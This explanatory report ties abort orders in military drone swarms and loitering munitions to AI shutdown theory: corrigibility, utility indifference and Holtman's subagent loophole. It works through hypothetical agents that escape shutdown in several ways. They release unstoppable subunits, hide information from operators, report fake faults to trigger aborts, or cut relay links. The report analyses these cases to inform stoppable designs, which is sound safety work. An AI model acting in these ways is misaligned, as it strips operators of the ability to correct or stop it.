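# Abort orders in drone swarms and the subagent problem in shutdown design

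## Why a stop order can fail when machines command other machines

An abort order is a command to end a mission or an attack already under way. When one pilot flies one drone, the order goes only to that drone, and the pilot can see on the video feed whether it turned away. But if that drone has launched or is directing others, it may stop perfectly while they fly on to their targets, because nothing makes them stop when it does.

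Military engineers treat the failure of a stop order as a problem of radios, software and procedure. Since at least 2015, AI safety researchers have looked for ways to build an artificial agent (a system that chooses actions to reach a goal) that has no reason to resist being stopped. Their designs mostly deal with stopping the agent itself and are less useful for stopping other agents it may set to work. In the theoretical papers, these other agents are called subagents. For drones, this report uses the plainer word subunit, meaning any machine that another machine launches, commands or coordinates. The machine that releases or directs a subunit is its launching unit, and the chain is the path of an order from the human operator through each launching unit to the last subunit.

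### Swarms, carriers and delegated missions

A swarm, in the strict sense, is a group of drones that share information in flight and adjust to one another. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) counts "swarm" among the most overused words of the war in Ukraine, because reports routinely apply it to large Russian attacks with Shahed drones, and many aircraft can be in the air at once without coordinating. Drones in light shows also differ from a swarm, since they typically follow pre-programmed routes under central control (DroneDJ, 2026). Under central control, a stop can start from the one place where decisions are made, but in a swarm the aircraft make some of the decisions, so a stop has to take effect in each of them.

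A loitering munition is a drone that waits over an area and attacks by crashing into its target. It can start from the ground, or a larger aircraft can carry it part of the way and release it, which saves its battery for the last stretch. Both armies in Ukraine fly similar carriers but load them with FPV drones, small craft that a pilot steers by the picture from an onboard camera. 24 Канал (2026), in *Б'ю навіть по цивільних*, describes the "mother drone" as a large uncrewed aircraft that holds several FPV drones. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, reported that such carriers were on the rise by late 2025. One Ukrainian model, the KARA, sells for about $10,000 on a state marketplace. It can release FPV drones deep behind Russian lines, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's new drone ferries FPV drones deep behind Russian lines*. It can also drop bombs, strike a target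 itself or relay radio signals. A carrier that relays signals for the drones it has released is quite possibly their only link to the operator.

A pilot flying an FPV drone can abort an attack by turning the drone away, as long as the link holds. Aborting is harder when the carrier hands another machine a delegated sub-mission, which is a part of the mission that the receiving machine is free to finish on its own, such as searching a stretch of road and attacking any missile launcher there. The receiving machine needs no further orders to complete the task, so cutting off its orders will not stop the machine.

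Software from the company Swarmer already delegates in this way in combat. The Wall Street Journal reported on it in September 2025, and Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* quotes the article. Operators commonly send one reconnaissance drone and two drones with small bombs against a trench. The operator sets a target zone and orders the drones to engage once they have spotted an enemy position. The reconnaissance drone maps the route for the bombers, and the software then determines when to release the bombs and from which drone. A Ukrainian officer told the Journal that his unit had used the technology more than a hundred times, typically with three drones. Other units had flown as many as eight together, and the company had tested 25. Mintz, the law firm that represented Swarmer when it went public, says drones with the company's software have flown over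 100,000 combat missions, a figure that does not separate swarm attacks from other flights.

*Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of the Journal's report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Swarmer's operator can abort a mission. This claim calls for some caution because it is missing from the passages that Slashdot quotes, and because the summary credits a Ukrainian officer with a remark that the Journal attributes to Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko ("You set the target and the drones do the rest"). Even if the operator can abort, the summary says that the operator can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, a restriction that helps the drones avoid enemy interference with their communications, and that the drones keep attacking until their software recognizes that the target is gone. An order that just misses one transmission waits up to a minute for the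 next, and a drone flying at 15 meters per second covers 900 meters in that time.

The Pentagon wants one person to command many more machines. At present, according to Breaking Defense (2026), each drone needs at least one trained operator, who directs it constantly in all but the most basic tasks. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, joined the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in offering up to $100 million in prizes for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator." The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) defines this as a layer of technology that translates a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into machine execution across a fleet. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that in November the Department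 of War announced it had advanced the program and would publish the results when the challenge was complete. Thales is flight-testing a comparable one-operator system, SwarmMaster, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* (2026).

An orchestrator adds a step between the operator and every vehicle by turning plain language into detailed commands. To carry out an order such as "Call it off," the software would have to work out which vehicles the operator means, what each of them is doing at that moment and what ending that activity would involve.

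Systems also differ in when the operator has control. *Multi-drone control* (2026), from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes group flights that carry cargo to the front. The operator marks an area on a map, the system calculates routes for the whole group, and the drones fly there autonomously without GPS. The operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. The drone software company Auterion reversed this order in a demonstration on a Maryland farm, which Bloomberg reported in August 2026 and InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) recounts in Ukrainian. Using the picture from the lead drone's camera, the operator picked out five points on a tank, then lifted a safety cover and pressed one button. Five small quadcopters flew the last 200 meters autonomously, each locked onto its own patch of pixels, and hit the tank one after another with chalk charges in place of explosives.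 The account mentions no operator input after the button was pressed.

Auterion has also flown a small group of drones with live warheads. Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program* (2026) includes a company statement that a single operator at Camp Blanding in Florida commanded three strike drones against three separate targets at the same time.

### What the shutdown designs promise about a single agent

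*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score on some measure of success. For almost any measure, the agent scores higher if it keeps operating, so it has a reason to prevent its own shutdown even without fear or malice. The paper uses a small model to show that rewarding the agent for stopping does not solve the problem. If the reward is too low, the agent gains by keeping the order from coming, and if it is too high, the agent gains by provoking the order, in the worst case by doing harm on purpose so that somebody presses the button.

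Soares and colleagues grant that programmers can easily make a simple machine stop at the press of a button. The problem arises with an agent capable enough to consider disabling the button, manipulating the people who might press it, or building new agents that have no button. The researchers also say they do not expect anyone to use these techniques to attach literal buttons to real agents; the button is a small model for studying correction in general. Nothing in the public accounts of the drones above suggests that they could plot against their operators, so the theory should not be read as a description of them.

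A stop order can also fail without any machine plotting against it. Planning software that assigns targets to raise a mission score may treat a drone that obeyed an abort like one that crashed, and send a replacement, unless its designers have made it distinguish the two. What the objective rewards therefore matters even in systems far less intelligent than those the theorists had in mind. The theorists have three main proposals for getting that objective right.

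Utility indifference uses two scores. The normal utility measures how well the agent does its mission, and the shutdown utility measures how properly it stops after an order. The design adds a compensating score so that the agent expects the same total with or without a stop order. This is meant to ensure that the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing the order. A drone built this way would have no reason to hide a fault from its operator or fake one. After the order, only the shutdown utility counts, so the agent does best by stopping.

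Safe interruptibility, which Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong introduced in 2016, is a property of agents that learn by trial and error. Suppose that trainers cut a practice flight short whenever a drone strays toward a certain road. An ordinary learner receives less reward on those flights, so it may learn to avoid whatever tends to come before an interruption, which could be the road or the trainers' line of sight. A safely interruptible drone learns the same behavior it would have learned without interruptions, so the interruptions do not teach it to avoid the road either. The property concerns how stops affect learning and assumes that the stop itself works.

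Shutdown-neutral preferences, an idea of the philosopher Elliott Thornley, limit which outcomes the agent ranks. The agent still compares two missions that end at the same moment, and prefers the one in which it finds the right vehicle. But it has no ranking between a mission that ends at noon and one that ends at one o'clock. This is sturdier than a tie because a small bonus on one side would break a tie but generally leaves unranked outcomes unranked. Given some further conditions on how the agent chooses, it will not use fuel, time or anything else it values to delay or hasten its own shutdown.

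### The subagent problem

All three promises concern only the agent's own stopping, but an agent may also act through others. A carrier aircraft could satisfy all three if it had no reason to block an abort order, had not learned ways to evade one, and was neutral about when its flight ended. When ordered to abort, it would break off and fly home, but the munitions it had released ten minutes earlier would carry on with the tasks it gave them.

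Soares and colleagues recognized this gap and covered it in their list of five requirements for a good objective. The objective should make the agent stop when somebody presses the shutdown button, and give it no incentive to prevent the press and none to cause it. It should let the agent create subagents and successors "only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands." Otherwise, the agent should carry on with its normal task. In 2015 they knew of no objective that met all five requirements.

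The fourth demand was written for an agent that builds other agents, but a carrier does not build its munitions. People at a factory did that, and they decided whether each munition would have a working abort function. But the carrier, or the software that runs it, may choose when to release a munition, which task to give it, which machine it takes orders from, and whether it stays within radio range. Each of those choices can turn a stoppable munition into one that nobody can stop in practice, so the demand has to cover launching and directing as well as building.

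A carrier drone can obey a stop order while its munitions keep attacking, either because the designers overlooked them or because the mission score rewards this outcome. In the simpler case, the objective does not mention subunits, so a carrier that abandons twenty munitions in mid-attack still counts as having stopped properly. Theorists worry more about the second case. If the mission score still counts what the munitions achieve, a carrier whose planner predicts a possible abort may score higher by releasing them early, with tasks they can finish alone. The carrier then shuts down when ordered, but the order does little to stop the mission.

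### One operator, one carrier, twenty munitions

Suppose an operator sends a carrier aircraft to find and destroy a column of missile launchers on a valley road. The carrier releases 20 loitering munitions in four groups of five and gives each group its own stretch of the road. One munition in each group leads the other four. It compares what the five cameras show and assigns the targets. The operator has a radio link to the carrier, the carrier to the four leaders, and each leader to its four followers. Each of the 16 followers is therefore three links from the operator.

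Some minutes into the search, the operator learns that buses full of evacuees have joined the column, and sends an abort order. All twenty-one machines have to act on it, because any one that doesn't may be diving at a bus. The abort can fail in four places. Better objectives for the carrier and the leaders could help with the first and third, but the abort can still fail at the second and fourth even if every machine's objectives are flawless.

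1. The subunit was never stoppable. A follower may have no function for breaking off once it has locked onto a vehicle, or the carrier may have released it with a setting that shuts out new orders. The order arrives in perfect condition and changes nothing. This is the failure that the fourth demand of Soares and colleagues aims to exclude.

2. The order did not arrive. An enemy jams the frequency, or a ridge blocks the signal. If one leader crashes, four followers lose their only link to the carrier at a stroke, although all four may be in working order and quite able to stop. What they do next depends on what their designers chose for them to do in silence.

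3. The other units took over the task. Swarmer's drones adapt if one of them runs out of battery, as Kupriienko told the Journal, and that is a selling point, since a group that copes with losses is hard to defeat. The name for the automatic handing of a lost unit's task to another unit is task reallocation. Now let the abort reach only the first group. Its five munitions turn away, the software in the other three groups registers five vehicles without an attacker, and it assigns them afresh. Every machine that received the order obeyed it, and the buses are no safer.

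4. Nobody could tell whether all had stopped. The operator's screen shows 18 munitions that have confirmed the abort. The two missing ones may have crashed, or their transmitters may have failed after they turned away, or they may still be attacking. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group when the Pentagon's challenge opened in January 2026, asked in the Defense Innovation Unit's announcement that the human "always maintains a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why." With two munitions silent, the operator does not have that understanding, and has perhaps a minute in which to decide whether to warn the people on the road.

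## Decide which machines count and what "stopped" means for each

A screen showing 18 confirmed aborts out of 20 tells the operator little unless the designers have defined "aborted." A munition could report it when it receives the order, when it breaks off its dive, or when it is on the ground with a safe warhead. The carrier could report it after turning for home and leaving all 20 munitions behind. Designers should therefore define a completed stop before choosing radios or software, because engineers will build and test the abort against that definition.

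### Obeying and having stopped are separate events

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give a mathematical model of shutdown that has a place for the machines a system has set to work. The model has five parts, in order of time:

1. D1 is an early decision. It covers what the system does before anyone asks it to stop. In the running example, the carrier releases the munitions, gives each group a stretch of road and sets which orders they will accept.
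2. H is the human's request. H = 0 means "shut down."
3. D2 is a later decision, in which the system obeys the request or does not.
4. S is the shutdown itself. S = 0 only when the system and any subagents have shut down.
5. U is the value of the outcome to the human, with zero as the neutral level.

Carey and Everitt separate the decision to obey, D2, from the shutdown, S. This lets them represent a system that is unable to shut down because it created disobedient subagents at D1. It also lets them represent a robot that stops when a person pulls the plug, regardless of what it has decided.

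If the carrier released one group with a setting that blocks new orders, the mistake happened at D1. The carrier can still obey at D2, but S stays at 1.

For a chain, it helps to give each machine its own S, with 0 for stopped and 1 for not stopped. The S of the whole chain is the largest of the 21 values, so it stays at 1 if even one munition has not stopped. If each machine had a 99 percent chance of stopping, independently of the others, the whole chain would stop in about 81 percent of aborts (0.99 to the power of 21). Failures in a real chain would not be independent, because losing one leader cuts off four followers, so the true figure could be quite different.

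Carey and Everitt call a system "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions: obedience, vigilance and caution.

Obedience means that the system and its subagents shut down whenever the human asks, or P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that the request is imposed from outside the model, so the condition also covers requests that would never come up in practice. A weaker version covers only the requests that do come up. Suppose a carrier's planner can predict aborts, and the carrier releases unstoppable munitions only on missions where no abort order will come. It passes the weaker test because it never disobeys an actual order, but it fails the full test because an order on those missions would not have stopped the munitions.

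Vigilance requires the human to ask for shutdown whenever stopping has a higher expected value than continuing, given the information they have. An operator who has not yet heard about the buses can therefore be vigilant without sending an order. The system has to ensure this vigilance, so it must not avoid an abort by deceiving the operator or withholding information. Carey and Everitt concede that their approach takes constant supervision, which may be impractical. One person watching twenty cameras, for example, may not be able to keep up.

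Caution means that shutting the system down does no harm on average, so the expected value of U if it is made to stop is at least zero. Without this condition, a system could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would never ask it to stop. A munition with nowhere safe to come down poses a similar problem, since an operator who sees it circling over a village may prefer to let it hit its target. Because the condition is an average, a design could meet it and still have a few minutes in every flight when all the ways of stopping are bad. A drone designer would do better to apply it to each phase of the flight separately.

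Together, the three conditions guarantee that the human's expected outcome is no worse than neutral. Whenever stopping is the better option, a vigilant human asks for it and an obedient system stops. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The system therefore does at least as well as one that always stops, and caution ensures that the value of always stopping is at least zero.

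### Why "shut down" is hard to define

Obedience is the only one of the three conditions that doesn't require knowledge of what the human values, but it does require a definition of S. In their 2015 paper, Soares and colleagues assumed that programmers could write a score for proper shutdown, an assumption they called unrealistic. A program that runs on one computer and has had little effect on the outside world can save its state and switch off the power. Shutdown is harder for an agent that is halfway through constructing a building. If it lets go of its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down what it has built, parts of it must stay active for hours or days. If it is told to dispose of dangerous materials, it could follow the wording of the instruction but defeat its purpose, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation.

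Loitering munitions raise the same three difficulties. If the power is cut to a munition flying at 200 meters, it falls with its warhead. Flying twenty of them home takes minutes, and their motors, radios and navigation must work throughout. And a rule that no stopped munition may hold a live warhead is satisfied when a munition explodes, even if it explodes against a bus.

Carey and Everitt add that switching a system off may be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, and useless if it has outsourced its work to other agents. They write that the agent should ideally "cease its influence on the world" and responsibly hand control back to the user. This is a better standard for a chain than silence or stillness because it covers the targets and tasks a machine has already passed on.

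### Machines that support an attack without making it

A definition of "stopped" can cover every machine that does visible damage and still miss one that makes the damage possible. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, describes a simulated car factory. The agent running it earns 2 points for each petrol car until people press a button to stop their production, and loses 2 points for each one made afterwards. An electric car always earns 1 point. Several versions of the agent avoid building a second petrol car line that ignores stop signals, because petrol cars made after the button press would lower their score.

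Holtman then imagines a new line, run by a subagent, that makes only petrol engines. The shutdown score counts only finished cars, so engines don't affect it, and none of the agents has any incentive to give the engine line a stop function. After the button press, the factory could stop making petrol cars and get a perfect shutdown score while the subagent kept making petrol engines.

A scout drone can contribute to attacks even after the swarm's munitions have stopped. Suppose the designers define a completed stop as "no munition is attacking." The munitions turn away, but the scout keeps finding vehicles and sending their positions to any armed unit that accepts its reports, perhaps an artillery battery outside the swarm. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) reports that the American company AeroVironment advertises a kit that sends target positions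 and live video from its surveillance drones to the operators of its Switchblade munitions. Russia's Lancet-3 can reportedly take targets from other reconnaissance drones.

But landing the scout at once could be a mistake, because its camera may provide the only view of the two silent munitions. For a scout, "stopped" should mean that it no longer passes targets to weapons, but it may keep sending pictures to the operator. In the running example, the carrier must stop releasing munitions and assigning stretches of road, the leaders must stop assigning targets, and all twenty munitions must stop attacking. Every machine may keep reporting its position.

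Holtman considers four ways to close the loophole, and they suit drones unequally:

- An agent that is unsure what it will need later has a reason to build subagents it can stop and redirect. Holtman's proof relies on this incentive. It is probably weaker for a carrier whose munitions will be gone within the hour.
- Society could make components with built-in stop functions cheaper than those without. A military buyer can go further and refuse to buy any munition that lacks one.
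- The shutdown score could penalize every unstoppable subagent that the agent originally created. Holtman warns that "created" and "stopped" would need definitions with few loopholes. Read literally, this one would miss all twenty munitions, which the carrier releases but does not create.
- Designers could keep the agent's processes clearly apart from other people's, and define a stop as the least possible motion and energy use in whatever the agent owns. That works better for a factory than for aircraft, which have to keep moving to stay up.

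The problem Holtman raises is that a very capable agent may create subagents nobody foresaw. A military unit, however, can list its 21 machines before takeoff, along with what each one contributes to the attack and what it must stop doing. The list would also have to name any outside unit that receives targets from the swarm.

### What a munition can still do in each phase of flight

In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) studied 24 models and found that most loitering munitions on the market are advertised with an "abort" or "wave-off" function, which lets the operator call off a strike over a two-way link. They relied on brochures, press releases and news reports, and had neither used the weapons nor watched real tests, so the descriptions are evidence of what makers offer rather than of what works in combat.

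The makers use the word "abort" for quite different actions. The Switchblade 600's operator can call off an attack at any time if civilians appear near the target, then send the munition against the same target or another one, according to ASD News' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020). ASD News' *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munition* (2025) reports the same feature in the current Switchblades. This wave-off only pauses the attack, because the munition stays in the air with its warhead and can still be sent against a target. Watts and Bode note that the Israeli Hero-120 can also fly to a recovery area after an abort. The maker of Fire Shadow, a British munition since cancelled, promised that operators could divert it at the last moment. Operators of SkyStriker, another Israeli model, can do so until two seconds before impact, according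 to StrategyPage's *Suicide Attacks No Longer Mandatory* (2017). If SkyStriker finds no target, it can return and land with a parachute and an airbag.

Two munitions from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) show that an operator's ability to abort an attack depends on the design. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) describes a munition that can fly for nine hours, supervised by a remote human who can abort the attack. IAI's *HARPY* (2025) describes a "fire and forget" weapon that finds and attacks enemy radars by itself, and lists no operator abort. According to Watts and Bode, the Harpy does break off and return to circling if the radar shuts down, but this means the enemy's radar crew controls the abort. If a munition has no operator abort, its operator can stop it only before release.

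A weapon that homes on radar can still allow an operator to abort its attack. Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* reports that the smaller Mini Harpy combines radar homing with camera guidance by a human, and that IAI says operators can call off an attack at any stage.

To show when the options run out, we assume that the twenty munitions in the running example have the performance listed in AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600*: 40 minutes' endurance, a cruising speed of 104 kilometers per hour, a top speed of 160, and a normal altitude below about 210 meters. We also assume that they can land, as SkyStriker can, and that their recovery area is 15 kilometers from the road.

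| Phase | Stop available | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| On the carrier | Stay aboard and go home with the carrier | At release |
| In transit | Return and land, or circle away from the road | When the battery holds only enough for the flight back |
| Loitering over the road | Circle, then return; with too little battery left, fly to a safe impact point and disarm the warhead | About 31 minutes after release for the return; later for the safe impact point, depending on its distance |
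| Final dive | Pull out and circle, or divert to a safe impact point | 2.2 seconds before impact in a vertical dive, 0.6 seconds in a 30-degree dive |
| After the last chance to pull out | Disarm the warhead, if the design allows it | At detonation |

The flight to the recovery area takes about nine minutes, which leaves 31 of the 40 for everything else. Circling uses the same battery, so it can only be a temporary stop. If the abort order is only to circle, twenty munitions will eventually fall near the road. The order, or the software that receives it, has to specify what the munitions do next, and somebody has to choose the safe impact points before launch.

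How late a munition can pull out of a dive depends on its turning radius, which is v²/a for a speed v and a sideways acceleration a. At 160 kilometers per hour (44 meters per second) and an assumed sideways acceleration of twice gravity, the radius is about 100 meters. In a vertical dive, the munition therefore has to start pulling out 100 meters above the ground, 2.2 seconds before impact. In a 30-degree dive, it has less far to turn and can start 0.6 seconds before impact. In either case it would only just clear the ground, so the practical limits come earlier.

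The order also takes time to arrive. If each of the three links to a follower adds half a second, the operator has to send it 1.5 seconds sooner. A vertical dive from 210 meters lasts less than five seconds, which leaves about one second to notice a bus and react. A 30-degree dive lasts nearly ten seconds and leaves more than seven. A shallow dive therefore gives the operator longer to abort, though it may also give the enemy more time to shoot the munition down. An operator who can transmit only once a minute, as Swarmer's reportedly does, would usually have no chance to send the order during either dive.

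This calculation gives a limit of about two seconds for a steep dive under direct control, close to the figure advertised for SkyStriker. For a follower at the end of the chain, the limit would be nearly four seconds. Past that point, the operator can only disarm the munition, but a 15-kilogram munition moving at 160 kilometers per hour can kill without exploding. Arming late is safer. The Switchblade 300's operator arms it when designating a target, according to Watts and Bode, so a munition that is still searching does not need a live warhead.

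### Stop the relays last

The 21 machines should not all stop at the same moment, because some of them relay the abort order to others. Janes reports that AeroVironment's Jump 20 drone can launch a Switchblade 300 and then relay its signals from a higher altitude, which extends the munition's range beyond 10 kilometers. For the Switchblade 600, AeroVironment gives a range of 40 kilometers, or more than 90 with relays. A munition in the outer half of the relayed range may have no other link to its operator. If the relay aircraft lands as soon as it receives an abort order, the munition can lose contact before the order reaches it.

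The solution is for a relay to stop taking part in the attack but keep passing messages. When the abort order arrives, the carrier immediately passes it on, releases no more munitions and gives out no more tasks. It keeps relaying until every munition has landed or come down at its safe impact point, or until the operator has another link to those still flying. The leaders do the same for their followers. If the farthest munition needs nine minutes to get home, the carrier has to stay within radio range for at least nine minutes after the abort, and its fuel reserve has to include that time from the start of the mission.

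A leader that is diving at a bus has to forward the order first and then pull out. It should go back to circling if it can, because even a harmless crash on a hillside would leave its four followers without a link. If the leader cannot avoid a crash, the followers will have only the order it has already forwarded, which is another reason to include in that order what they should do after circling.

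Even an orderly stop takes time to reach every subagent. In Holtman's simulation, a stoppable second assembly line acts on the stop signal one time step late, so it builds ten more petrol cars after the button press. A swarm's designers should work out what the munitions can do during the same kind of delay, and include that delay in the time they promise for a completed stop.

The route an abort order must take can also change in flight. In September 2025, AeroVironment announced the first launch of a Switchblade 600 loitering munition from an MQ-9A Reaper, a large uncrewed aircraft (ASD News, *AV Switchblade 600 Loitering Munition System Achieves Pivotal Milestone*, 2025). The Reaper launched two munitions over a test range in Arizona. After launch, an operator in the Reaper's ground station handed control of the Switchblade to a user closer to the area of operations (SMG Conferences, *MQ-9A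 Reaper Successfully Launches Switchblade 600 Loitering Munition for the First Time*). The list of machines therefore needs to show who can stop each one at any moment, and it has to change with every handover. Otherwise the Reaper's crew might recall their own aircraft and believe they had called off the attack, when the only person able to stop the munition had not received the abort order.

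## Check whether the launching unit has a reason to keep its subunits stoppable

By the time the operator learns about the buses, the carrier's planning software may already have decided which munitions to load, where to send them, and how far from them the carrier should fly. These decisions affect whether an abort order can still stop the munitions. If the software decides by comparing scores, its designers can work out before the first flight whether it has a reason to keep the munitions stoppable. Soares and colleagues analyzed utility indifference, which gives an agent a compensating score when it receives a stop order, and found that an agent designed this way has no reason to keep its subunits stoppable.

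### One choice before the order and one after it

Their model has three steps. The agent takes a first action, a₁. The programmers then either press the shutdown button or leave it alone. The agent observes which they did and takes a second action, a₂. For the carrier, a₁ could be the choice of munitions, and a₂ is what it does after the operator calls off the attack or lets it continue. The agent knows how likely the programmers are to press the button after each possible a₁. It plans backward, finding the best a₂ for each case and then the a₁ with the highest expected score.

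The normal utility, Uₙ, scores how well the unit carries out the mission, and the shutdown utility, Uₛ, scores how well it stops. Soares and colleagues let Uₛ depend on the unit's actions both before and after the stop order, so it can penalize building an unstoppable machine at the start.

The obvious way to combine the two scores is to count Uₙ if no order comes and Uₛ if one does. To keep the agent from trying to cause or prevent an order, the programmers would have to set the reward for stopping equal to the mission score in advance, but the value of a mission changes as it goes on. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent, then wins the lottery and has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. A carrier that finds the whole column of missile launchers in its first minute has much the same reason to prevent an abort.

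### The compensating score

The idea of letting the agent do the balancing comes from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*. Armstrong imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI would simply add the detonator to the list of things it had to take control of. Armstrong proposed rescaling the AI's utility so that it valued the explosion and its absence equally, which programmers could do even if they did not understand the rest of that utility. Soares and colleagues adapted this to the shutdown button:

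- If no order comes, U = Uₙ.
- If an order comes, U = Uₛ + f(a₁).

The correcting term is

f(a₁) = E[Uₙ | no order; a₁] − E[Uₛ | order; a₁].

E is the average the agent expects after taking a₁. The term adds what the agent would have expected from the mission if no order had come, which removes the reason to prevent an order. It subtracts what the agent expects to score for stopping, which is meant to remove the reason to cause an order. In a longer mission, f needs a new value for every possible history.

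Theorem 3 in the paper shows that, after the order, the agent chooses a₂ exactly as if the shutdown utility were its only score. It has already taken a₁ by then, so f adds the same amount to every option and cannot change which one is best.

Theorem 4 covers the choice of a₁. If an order comes, the agent expects Uₛ plus f, and writing out f gives

E[Uₛ | order; a₁] + E[Uₙ | no order; a₁] − E[Uₛ | order; a₁] = E[Uₙ | no order; a₁].

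If the order comes, the two shutdown terms cancel, leaving the mission score that the agent would expect without an order. It expects the same score if no order comes, so it ranks its first actions by that score alone. As its designers intended, a carrier built this way won't sacrifice any mission value just to make an abort order less likely. But neither the shutdown utility nor the probability of an order affects its choice. By Theorem 5, until the order comes, the agent acts exactly like one that has only a mission score and believes that nobody will press the button.

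### The receiver that the carrier leaves behind

Suppose the planning software can load munitions with or without a receiver for abort orders. The receivers add weight, so a mission with them is worth 99 instead of 100. The probability of an abort order is 0.3. If one comes, the shutdown utility is 0 if every munition has a receiver and −1,000 if none does, which is −50 for each of the twenty munitions that keep attacking.

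| | Without receivers | With receivers |
|---|---|---|
| Mission value if no order comes | 100 | 99 |
| Shutdown utility if an order comes | −1,000 | 0 |
| Expected score without compensation | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−1,000) = −230 | 0.7 × 99 + 0.3 × 0 = 69.3 |
| Compensating score f | 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100 | 99 − 0 = 99 |
| Score after an order, with compensation | −1,000 + 1,100 = 100 | 0 + 99 = 99 |
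| Expected score with compensation | 100 | 99 |

Without compensation, the carrier takes the munitions with receivers. Any penalty above about 2.3 would be enough to make it do so, and the actual penalty is far larger. But the carrier could raise its score from 69.3 to 99 by making sure that no abort order ever came, and to 100 by also leaving the receivers behind, so it has a reason to hold back the pictures of the buses.

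With compensation, that reason disappears, but the carrier now leaves the receivers behind. Raising the penalty does not help. If the shutdown utility without receivers were minus one million, f would rise to 1,000,100 and the total would still be 100. The carrier leaves them behind even if the operator is almost certain to call off the attack. By Theorem 6, the agent takes whichever action is better for the mission, however small the advantage and however much worse the action is at shutdown. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent about to write the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It would not spend any time or computing power on making the machines halt at a shutdown command if that hindered the project at all.

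The compensation covers every loss the agent suffers by stopping, including those it causes itself, so the agent has no incentive to prevent them. A driver whose insurance repaid every loss in full would likewise have no financial reason to pay for better brakes. The Arbital entry *Utility indifference* traces the problem to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility in f, which makes the compensation larger when the agent's prospects under that utility are worse.

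Calculating f once and freezing it would preserve the penalty, but it could also give the carrier a reason to prevent an abort. If f were fixed at 99, the option without receivers would score 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−1,000 + 99) = −200.3, so the carrier would take the receivers. If the search then went so well that the mission was worth 150, an abort order would still bring only 99, and the carrier would gain by preventing it. The agent stays indifferent only if the correction changes with the mission's value, but that also cancels the penalty.

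Theorem 6 requires the unstoppable option to be better for the mission. If receivers neither help nor hurt the mission, the two options tie. If they help, perhaps because the operator can use them to send a munition to a better target, the carrier includes them. That outcome is fortunate but fragile, because the planner may drop the receivers when heavy jamming makes them useless for retargeting. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) reports similar brittleness in a naive version of utility indifference. In one example, the system lets people shut it down only because avoiding the button would give it slightly less utility. That version also fails to make systems preserve their shutdown properties in subagents.

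### Why the correction ignores preparation

A designer may want an agent to ignore its future goal. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert venue and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. If the robot adds up its rewards from both jobs, it does best by giving everybody a wristband, including teenagers. It then expects to earn 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough. A correction when the robot changes jobs removes any gain from preparing for the bar, so it goes back to judging guests by how old they look.

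Abort receivers, like extra wristbands, are preparation for a later job, in this case stopping well. The correction removes the reward for both. To reward the receivers but not the wristbands, designers would have to specify which preparations they want. Armstrong and O'Rourke hope that research will go beyond indifference, to agents that actively help people correct them.

Acting as if no order will come can also give an agent a reason to cause a stop order, even though it gains nothing from changing the probability of one alone. Suppose the carrier has an even chance of finding the column, and the mission is worth 100 if it does and nothing if it does not. Its expected score is 50. Now suppose it can arrange for an abort whenever it finds nothing, for example by reporting an engine fault that always leads the operator to call off the mission. Then every mission without an abort is one that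 found the column, so the expected score without an order is 100. The compensation gives aborted missions the same score of 100. Soares and colleagues, who use a coin toss for their example, call this managing the news. They think a different way of reasoning about the button might fix it, but they consider the failure over subagents harder to fix because the compensation that causes it is central to the method.

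### Three duties of a launching unit

A launching unit must send out stoppable machines, keep its link to them alive, and pass on the abort order when it comes. The receiver example covers only the first duty. Under utility indifference, the unit also has no reason to keep the link alive for a future abort, because only the mission score counts until the order comes.

Suppose the carrier has released munitions with receivers and can now either circle in view of the four group leaders or drop behind a ridge. Dropping behind the ridge makes it safer from enemy fire, which slightly raises the expected value of the mission, but the leaders can no longer receive its signals. A utility-indifferent carrier drops behind the ridge because it has no reason to preserve its link to the leaders, and it has no reason to protect its own link to the operator either. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value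 Selection for Artificial Agents*, accepts that the AI in the original scheme has no motive to protect the button and may take it apart if it needs the raw materials. Armstrong writes that designers must therefore combine indifference with "more active measures."

Forwarding the order differs from choosing munitions because the carrier does it after the order has arrived. By Theorem 3, only the shutdown utility then matters. If the munitions have receivers and the link works, forwarding the order yields 0 + 99 = 99 and withholding it yields −1,000 + 99 = −901, so the carrier forwards it. The carrier does so because of the penalty, which made no difference to its choice of munitions.

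But this works only if the shutdown utility counts the munitions. If it counts only the carrier's own return, the carrier gets 99 whether or not it forwards the order. If forwarding also delayed its return slightly, and the utility rewarded a quick return, the carrier would score higher by not forwarding the order. Designers should therefore make the shutdown utility depend on all 21 machines, although this alone will not make the carrier choose stoppable munitions.

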